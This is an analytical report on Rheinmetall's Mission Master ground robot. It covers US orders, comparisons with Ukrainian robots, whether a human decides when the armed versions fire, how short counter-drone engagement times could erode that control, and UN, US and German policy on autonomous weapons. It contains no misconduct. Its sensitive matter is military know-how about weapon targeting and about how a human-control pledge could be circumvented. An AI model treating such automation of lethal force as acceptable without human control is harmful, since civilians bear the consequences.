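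The regiment put the equipment on a Mission Master instead. *4th Marines Validate Air-Inserted UGV to Enable Foot-Mobile Regimental COC* (Granados, 2026) reports that marines checked on 12 January 2026 that the vehicle could travel in a CH-53E heavy transport helicopter. On 28 January they flew it in during a formal evaluation of the regiment's combat readiness. A marine named White told Granados that five years earlier a command post on foot would have lasted only a few hours, but that with the vehicle it could comfortably work for several days without support.

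The Marines were reporting on their own experiment and gave no measurements. But the improvement is easy to understand, because the vehicle takes heavy electronics off people's backs. Very little of the benefit depends on PATH, since a quiet remote-controlled cart that fitted in the helicopter would have offered much of it.

### The sea trial in Portugal

Rheinmetall's sea-to-shore test in September 2025 took place during REPMUS, a NATO exercise led by the Portuguese Navy. According to Gosselin-Malo, 24 countries spent almost four weeks there testing 276 uncrewed systems, most of them boats and aircraft.

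Rheinmetall's Rancourt said the ship had sailed into "challenging waters", but he gave no distance, wave height or load, and did not make clear whether the vehicle steered itself or followed an operator's commands. These details matter because the SP2's stated top speed in water is only 5 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle released 2 km offshore would need 24 minutes to reach the beach in still water, or 40 minutes against a 2 km/h current. Anyone watching the coast could see it during that time.

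The Marines ordered equipment for such landings a year later, in September 2026. The order includes five amphibious kits for 12 vehicles, so fewer than half the vehicles can have one at the same time.

### The $7.28 million Marine order

That order works out to about $607,000 for each of the 12 vehicles, but the price also covers the amphibious kits, operator training, engineering support, technical documents and acceptance tests. Rheinmetall does not give a price for the vehicle alone. The Marines are also buying through another company, ADS Inc., and any fee it charges may be extra.

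The new vehicles are for the Warfighting Laboratory, and Rheinmetall says they are for evaluation, experimentation and developing new capabilities. The Marines have therefore not yet adopted the Mission Master as standard equipment, although a regiment has used it in a readiness evaluation. Sandboxx's *Marines conduct first air insert of an unmanned ground vehicle* (2026) noted that the American services have been slow to turn such experiments into programmes with their own regular funding.

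### What the US Army ordered in 2026

On 31 July, Rheinmetall (2026) announced an 18-month US Army contract for Project Sustainment, under which its American subsidiary will build hybrid vehicles to carry supplies to and from the front. FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment* gives the number of vehicles as four and the contract length as two years.

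These vehicles are not Mission Masters. They use a chassis from the American manufacturer Harbinger and autonomy from Forterra, and soldiers will be able to give them spoken orders through software from Primordial Labs. Rheinmetall did not explain why it chose Forterra's autonomy over its own PATH.

The Mission Master is part of the second project, Infantry Last Tactical Mile. The name refers to the dangerous stretch between support units and the front line, where the Army wants robots to bring supplies forward and take casualties back. On 11 August the Army selected six companies, including Rheinmetall and Forterra. Rheinmetall told Breaking Defense that it would offer the Mission Master SP-H with PATH (*Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, 2026). Each company is to deliver four prototypes.

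The Army had yet to finalise the contracts at the time of the announcement (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*), so the total of 44 vehicles above does not include these four. An Army unit is due to try the prototypes in early 2027, and its comments will inform the decision on which vehicles to produce. The trial will be a valuable test of the Mission Master because soldiers can compare it with rival vehicles built for the same job.

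### No known delivery to Ukraine

There is no known record of a Mission Master being delivered to Ukraine. The Government of Canada's *Canadian donations and military support to Ukraine*, updated on 16 December 2025, lists no ground robots, although Canada would be an obvious donor because Rheinmetall develops the vehicle there.

The Canadian list does include 29 Nanuk remote weapon stations, which Rheinmetall Canada built for armoured vehicles. It also includes 900 SkyRanger R70s, which are small aerial drones unrelated to Rheinmetall's Skyranger gun. The list does not rule out a donation from Germany, Britain or the Netherlands, a private purchase, or a delivery since December 2025. Still, Rheinmetall would have a strong commercial reason to publicise use in Ukraine, unless the customer asked for secrecy.

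Rheinmetall has an order for a different small vehicle for Ukraine, the Ermine. On 24 June 2025 the Dutch defence minister signed a contract for 20 Ermines, mainly for evacuating casualties near the front, as ASDNews' *1st Success for Rheinmetall Ermine* reported. This is more vehicles than in any single known order for the Mission Master.

The Ermine, from Rheinmetall's Dutch subsidiary, is a separate design with a diesel-electric drive. Unlike the Mission Master, it can carry a driver or run without one. Rheinmetall advertises a payload of up to a tonne and a range of over 1,000 km, depending on the version. A company representative told Rozouvan that the Dutch firm Demcon would supply part of the equipment for uncrewed use (*Netherlands to provide 20 quad and buggy Ermine manned/unmanned vehicles for Ukraine*). Delivery was due in 2026, but it is unclear whether any of the 20 vehicles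 for Ukraine have arrived.

### The robots that did reach Ukraine

Other European manufacturers have already delivered UGVs. Army Technology reported that Estonia's Milrem sent a THeMIS fitted with stretchers to a Ukrainian charity. RBC-Ukraine's *Germany arms Ukraine*, citing the German government's website, reported in 2023 that Germany had delivered seven more of these tracked robots, which mainly evacuate the wounded and carry supplies.

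By September 2026, the German company ARX Robotics and the engine manufacturer Deutz had delivered the first Gereon UGVs built in series at Deutz's plant in Ulm, according to hartpunkt's *DEUTZ und ARX Robotics liefern erste in Ulm in Serie gefertigte UGV* (2026). Ukraine also builds its own UGVs. In April 2025 its defence ministry approved one of them, the amphibious UNEX, for use at the front, as Gosselin-Malo noted in her report from Portugal.

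The biggest difference between Ukrainian ground robots and the Mission Master is price. US Army Captain Connor James put the price of the Vepr, a Ukrainian supply robot, at $8,000 to $20,000 in a January 2026 article cited by Sandboxx. The S-MET, the US Army's robotic mule, costs about $100,000. The Marines are paying $607,000 per Mission Master, enough to buy between 30 and 75 Veprs, although the Marines' price includes services that the Vepr's may not.

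Whether the cheaper robot is the better buy depends on how much each robot can deliver before the enemy destroys it. If a robot costs *P*, carries a load *L* on each trip and survives *n* trips, the cost of moving each kilogram is *P*/(*nL*), excluding fuel and repairs. A $20,000 robot that carried 200 kg and survived ten trips would deliver two tonnes at $10 per kilogram. A $607,000 vehicle carrying 1,000 kg would have to survive 61 trips to match that, or about 30 if the vehicle itself accounted for only half of the contract price.

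The load and the number of trips are assumptions, but they show what the expensive vehicle has to achieve. Better navigation could help it survive, for instance by letting it continue after an enemy has jammed its radio, but cannot protect it from every mine or drone. Each loss would cost as much as dozens of simple robots.

James argued that the US Army's current UGVs were too expensive for jobs in which losses are high, though he pointed out that even expensive UGVs often cost less than advanced drones and are harder to destroy. For an army that expects to lose many robots on each supply route, their price probably matters more than how they compare with drones. The Marines' command post differs because the equipment on board is itself valuable and losing it could cut off a regiment's communications.

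### The forecast of large orders

An executive at Rheinmetall Canada has forecast large UGV orders between 2025 and 2027. The Mission Master had not received any by early December 2026. Its largest known order from 2025 and 2026 is the 12 vehicles for the Marines, and the US Army's four prototypes would add little.

Canada has also turned to other suppliers. In September 2026 its Prime Minister announced the first purchases through a new marketplace for drones and ground robots, modelled on Ukraine's Brave1. Canada intended to buy the XRC RHINO UGV from Twenty20 Insight and the VTSE-TC UGV from Beonyx. The initial contracts, which also cover small aircraft, are worth up to 50 million Canadian dollars in total.

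Beonyx designs and builds its vehicle in Quebec, but the RHINO is built in a British factory, so Canada did not require a domestically made vehicle. The government named only the winners, and it is unclear whether Rheinmetall competed. Rheinmetall Canada was not selected for this early UGV purchase by Canada's armed forces.

The forecast could still prove right for the wider market. In 2024 the US Army paid two teams a total of $22 million to build eight prototypes each of a new version of the S-MET. The Army planned to choose one team in late fiscal 2027, which ends that September, and buy up to 2,195 vehicles, according to Breaking Defense (2024). That is about 50 times as many vehicles as all known Mission Master orders combined.

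Rheinmetall is in that competition against HDT, another American manufacturer. Its entry is a separate vehicle, developed with Textron Systems as the lead partner, so a win would not bring an order for Mission Masters. Rheinmetall (2024) cited the Mission Master only as evidence of its experience. The Mission Master's best-documented route to a large sale is the Army's last-mile project, in which five other companies are competing and soldiers have not yet tried the prototypes.

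## Who decides when an armed vehicle fires

Rheinmetall says that a person always decides when an armed Mission Master fires. The vehicle may drive itself to a firing position, but it can have a lot of autonomy in driving and still have none in firing. If it loses its radio link, it can keep driving, but the gun should not fire because nobody can order it to.

Rheinmetall has promised since at least 2020 that a human will decide when an armed Mission Master fires. Its release for the Armed Reconnaissance version, printed in Defense Advancement's *Rheinmetall unveils Autonomous Unmanned Armed Reconnaissance System* (2020), states, "Engagement of targets is remote-controlled, never autonomous." On its current product page, Rheinmetall commits to keeping a human in the loop whenever the vehicle uses force, so that it is "never a machine that decides when to open fire."

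### From detection to firing

The table divides an attack into five stages. It is based on the 2020 release and Defense Update's article about the same vehicle, which give the fullest public description of how an armed Mission Master finds and attacks a target.

| Stage | What the equipment does | What Rheinmetall assigns to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar and a ring of cameras scan the area, and software picks out changes | Receives the results |
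| Identify | A zoom camera examines suspicious objects, and software follows them and helps assess their intentions | Receives images and target data; the final judgement is not explicitly assigned |
| Aim | One sensor's detection can turn a camera or weapon towards the same spot | Controls the weapon station remotely |
| Authorise | Nothing | Decides whether and when to open fire |
| Fire | The weapon station carries out the order | Sends the order from a tablet |

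The promise is firm only for the last two stages. Defense Update reported in 2020 that Rheinmetall had already tested some of the surveillance software and was still developing autonomy for the weapon station, "not including actual firing." The company has not said what came of that work. Today, an operator might aim the gun by hand, or the software might pick out a target and aim the gun at it before the operator looks at the screen.

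Operators can also fire some weapons at targets the vehicle cannot see. Rheinmetall's Alain Tremblay told Janes that the 70 mm rockets could reach 2 km in direct fire and 7 km in indirect fire, when the operator has to rely on a drone or another observer to identify the target. With a loitering munition, the decision to attack comes after the Mission Master has launched it.

### Firing over a radio link

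The operator of a Mission Master sends the firing order by radio, whereas a gunner inside a crewed vehicle uses controls wired to the gun. The system therefore has to reject forged orders, old orders that an enemy has recorded and resent, and messages garbled by interference. It also has to stop firing if the link fails during a burst.

Rheinmetall has published only an outline of how it does this. Tremblay told Jackson that the company designed special safety hardware and software to meet NATO's "very difficult" standards for firing weapons over wireless networks. UXV Technologies built the handheld controller to those standards. Some customers wanted to fire weapons with it, and Rheinmetall gave everyone the same model so that soldiers could not take the wrong one into the field. Mönch's *Armed Variant for Evaluation in RPV Spiral 2*, on the armed vehicles for Britain, adds that the tablet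 has a built-in security circuit board.

Janes reports that Rheinmetall qualified the vehicle with its rockets under one NATO standard, STANAG 4568. Janes describes this as a standard for the interoperability of uncrewed vehicles, so qualifying under it does little to show whether the gun could fire by accident. Rheinmetall has not published test results for the firing link or said what the weapon does when the link drops.

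Video delay also matters, because a person running at 5 m/s will be 2.5 m from where they appear on the screen if the video reaches the operator half a second late. That could matter when a civilian is running past a soldier, though it may not when the target is a parked vehicle.

### In the loop, on the loop and autonomous

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person orders it to. If the human is instead on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, because an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

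In the Mission Master's published design, a human decides when to fire. The vehicle can drive itself, but a person fires its weapon remotely, even if software finds the target and aims the gun.

Outsiders cannot check whether the vehicles match that description because the necessary information is not public. They would need to know whether the firing circuit physically requires a signal from the tablet or whether a software setting could bypass it, and whether every customer receives the same version. They would also need the vehicle's records to see how long operators looked at a target before firing. The successful rocket demonstration in Sweden, which Janes says had a human in the loop, shows that the vehicle can fire on command but does not establish whether it could also fire without one.

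### Safer soldiers and hurried decisions

The best argument for armed UGVs is that they keep soldiers out of the line of fire. A machine gunner may be killed if he has to expose himself to shoot, but an operator behind a wall risks only the robot. The operator can also wait for a better look, since a mistake will not get him killed. Critics reply that a camera shows less than a person on the spot would see and hear, and that commanders may use force more readily when their own troops are safe. Both effects are plausible, and which is greater probably depends on the operator's orders.

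Software that finds targets could weaken the operator's role without removing it. Suppose the software examines 1,000 people, ten of whom are enemy fighters, and flags nine of the ten but also 5% of the others. It would then raise about 59 alerts, of which 50 would be false. An operator who has got used to pressing "confirm" would approve all 50 false alerts, which careful checking would have caught.

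The US Army has already had this problem with its Patriot air-defence missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The soldiers in charge accepted the classification and fired, killing both crew members. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at supervising automated systems for long periods and then stepping in at the critical moment.

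Software can also help the operator by spotting a person whom a tired soldier would miss or by warning that a target is near a hospital. But the operator needs time and an independent way to check the software's output. Rheinmetall's plans could leave less time for this. Defense Update described a Wolf Pack of two to six robots under one operator, and a company spokesperson told Janes that a single tablet can control a fleet. If several vehicles find targets at once, their requests all go to the same person.

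Judging intentions is harder still. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former US Army Ranger, recalls that a girl of about five or six circled his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats, apparently reporting the team's position to fighters by radio. Nobody on the team considered shooting her. Software could have correctly labelled her a scout, and an operator who saw only that label might have decided to shoot a child.

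### Lost links, blame and changes to the pledge

Jamming gives armies a reason to want weapons that can fire by themselves. A remotely fired gun is useless once its link is gone, and an enemy can then walk up to the vehicle. An army can reduce the problem with better radios or a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam but can snag or break. It can also accept that the gun will sometimes be unable to fire. The US Defense Department took a similar approach in a 2012 policy, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost its link could not attack targets that an operator had not already selected.

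That rule is a disadvantage in battle, and the disadvantage grows with the number of robots. Ukraine estimated that it needed 50,000 ground robots in 2026, according to Tech.eu's *ARX Robotics and Roboneers step up UGV collaboration for Ukraine's battlefield* (2026). Many would carry supplies rather than guns, but no army can easily spare a trained operator and a clear radio channel for each of tens of thousands of vehicles.

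It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a wrongful attack. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that fully autonomous weapons could leave nobody legally accountable. The Mission Master is an easier case because a particular person orders each shot. But if the software labelled a civilian as a fighter and the operator had four seconds to respond, the commander who set up the task and the company that wrote the software would bear some of the responsibility too. A record of what the operator saw would help investigators, but Rheinmetall does not say whether the vehicle keeps one.

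The final objection is that the pledge could change. An armed Mission Master already has radar, cameras, a computer and a motorised gun, which are most of what an autonomous weapon needs, so a software update might be enough to turn it into one. On the same page as its pledge, Rheinmetall offers to meet "any specific requirements of the client" and says that PATH will quickly incorporate new AI technology. A customer might also modify the vehicle after buying it.

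Rheinmetall could make it harder to remove the human decision by building a firing circuit that software cannot bypass, and a government could forbid the change as a condition of an export licence. An army that made the change secretly would also risk its own soldiers if the gun misidentified them. The pledge alone does not create these obstacles, so a buyer who wants a human to decide when the vehicle fires should require that in the contract and test for it.

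### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine already uses armed ground robots in combat. Espreso reported that Ukraine's military intelligence service had shown the Lyut, a robot with a machine gun, targeting Russian soldiers in the Sumy region. Foreign manufacturers have followed. Barton, in *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*, reports that Milrem fitted its THeMIS robot with the Buria, a remote weapon station with a 40 mm grenade launcher, and tested it with live ammunition in Ukraine in 2025. The Ukrainian company Frontline makes the Buria, which military units had used since January of that year, according to Mönch's *Milrem Robotics and Frontline integrate THeMIS UGV and BURIA RWS*.

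In the German-Ukrainian test of October 2026, ARX Robotics' Gereon carried the SABER, a remotely controlled weapon station from the Ukrainian company ROBONEERS. The two companies had signed their partnership in Kyiv on 4 October in front of Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to a company text in CPM Defence Network's *ARX Robotics und ROBONEERS ermöglichen Interoperabilität von SABER und GEREON* (2026), the first integration tests succeeded, and the partners will equip Gereons with SABERs armed with the M2 heavy machine gun or the MK 19 automatic grenade launcher by the end of 2026.

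That text does not mention how far away the operator was, whether the gun fired during the tests or what happens when the link fails. The vehicle's autonomy is also easy to misunderstand. *Germany and Ukraine test armed ground robot for frontline deployment* (Euronews, 2026) introduces it as remote-controlled, while Euronews' French edition calls it an autonomous combat robot.

These examples show that there is demand for remotely fired ground robots and that at least one has faced enemy soldiers. They provide little evidence of how well humans control the robots, because armies and manufacturers publicize successful shots but rarely report lost links or mistaken targets.

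### Seven seconds to shoot down a drone

The pledge is hardest to keep when the target is a drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h arrives about 29 seconds after radar detects it 800 m away. If trees or buildings hide it until it is 200 m away, it arrives in about seven seconds. These distances are illustrative, not measurements of Rheinmetall's system.

The operator gets only part of that time. Suppose the equipment takes five seconds to confirm the track and turn the camera and gun, and the gun has to hit the drone at least 50 m away, which takes off almost two more seconds. The table shows the time left for the operator.

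| Situation | Time until arrival | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| One drone at 100 km/h, detected at 800 m | 29 seconds | About 22 seconds |
| Four such drones together, reviewed in turn | 29 seconds | About 5 seconds each |
| One drone at 200 km/h, detected at 800 m | 14 seconds | 8 to 9 seconds |
| One drone at 100 km/h, detected at 200 m | 7 seconds | Less than half a second |

In 22 seconds, a trained person can check that the object is a drone and not a bird, ask whether it belongs to friendly troops, and look at what lies behind it. The last check matters because the gun fires 50 bullets in a one-second burst, and any that miss could hit something behind the drone. Five seconds is enough for a quick look at the image. In less than half a second, the operator can do little more than press the button in response to an alert, with little chance to decide whether to fire.

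Earlier warning would help, and the Skyranger version might get it through its link to larger air-defence systems if one of them has a better view of the drone. The other solution is to give permission in advance, for example to fire at any small aircraft that approaches from the east in the next ten minutes. A person would still choose the area, time and type of target, but the software would choose when to shoot. This arrangement, known as a human on the loop, would break Rheinmetall's promise that a machine never decides when to open fire.

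Rheinmetall has not said which arrangement the Skyranger version uses. The pledge covers every use of force, so the operator should have to approve each attack. But in a video title on its website, Rheinmetall describes an armed CXT as an "autonomous counter-UAS solution" (UAS means uncrewed aircraft system). "Autonomous" may refer to just the driving. Santos notes that the same gun can support troops in ground combat, so a buyer who wanted automatic fire against drones would need a reliable way to stop the gun from firing automatically at people.

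### The UN talks

The general laws of war apply to the Mission Master, though no international treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Its operator must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions to protect civilians, and avoid attacks that would cause them excessive harm.

Governments have discussed tighter rules for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the members' November 2026 review conference in Geneva backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally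 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The proposal failed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says Russia and the United States weakened the text over the week. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the last day. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

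The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and for limits on the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

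The Geneva outcome does not restrict the Mission Master. Even the ICRC's proposed ban would probably allow the vehicle as Rheinmetall describes it, because a person orders each shot. The ban would forbid a version that chose and shot people by itself. A version that fired automatically only at drones might be legal within limits on place, time and supervision.

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

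### US and German policy

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

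A Mission Master that fires only on an operator's order would not need that special approval, but the ordinary testing and training requirements would still apply. The directive also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as drones. It could therefore let the US military automate a counter-drone Mission Master further than Rheinmetall's pledge allows. Automatic fire at people would need the senior review. The directive covers only the US military, so it would not stop another country from using the vehicle differently.

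Germany has long rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control. In 2022 it joined France and several other European countries in proposing to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with some autonomy. The Mission Master as described would be acceptable under this position. A supervised counter-drone gun probably would be too, since a commander would switch it on and could stop it.

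Germany also supports ground robots. Merz attended the ARX signing, and in June 2026 Defence Blog's *2,000 combat robots ordered for Ukraine in Germany deal* reported that the German defence ministry is paying for 2,000 Ukrainian-designed TerMIT robots. The government objects to the loss of human control, but not to arming robots in general. It may also have limited influence over the Mission Master, because Rheinmetall develops the vehicle in Canada and would normally need Canadian permission to export it from there.
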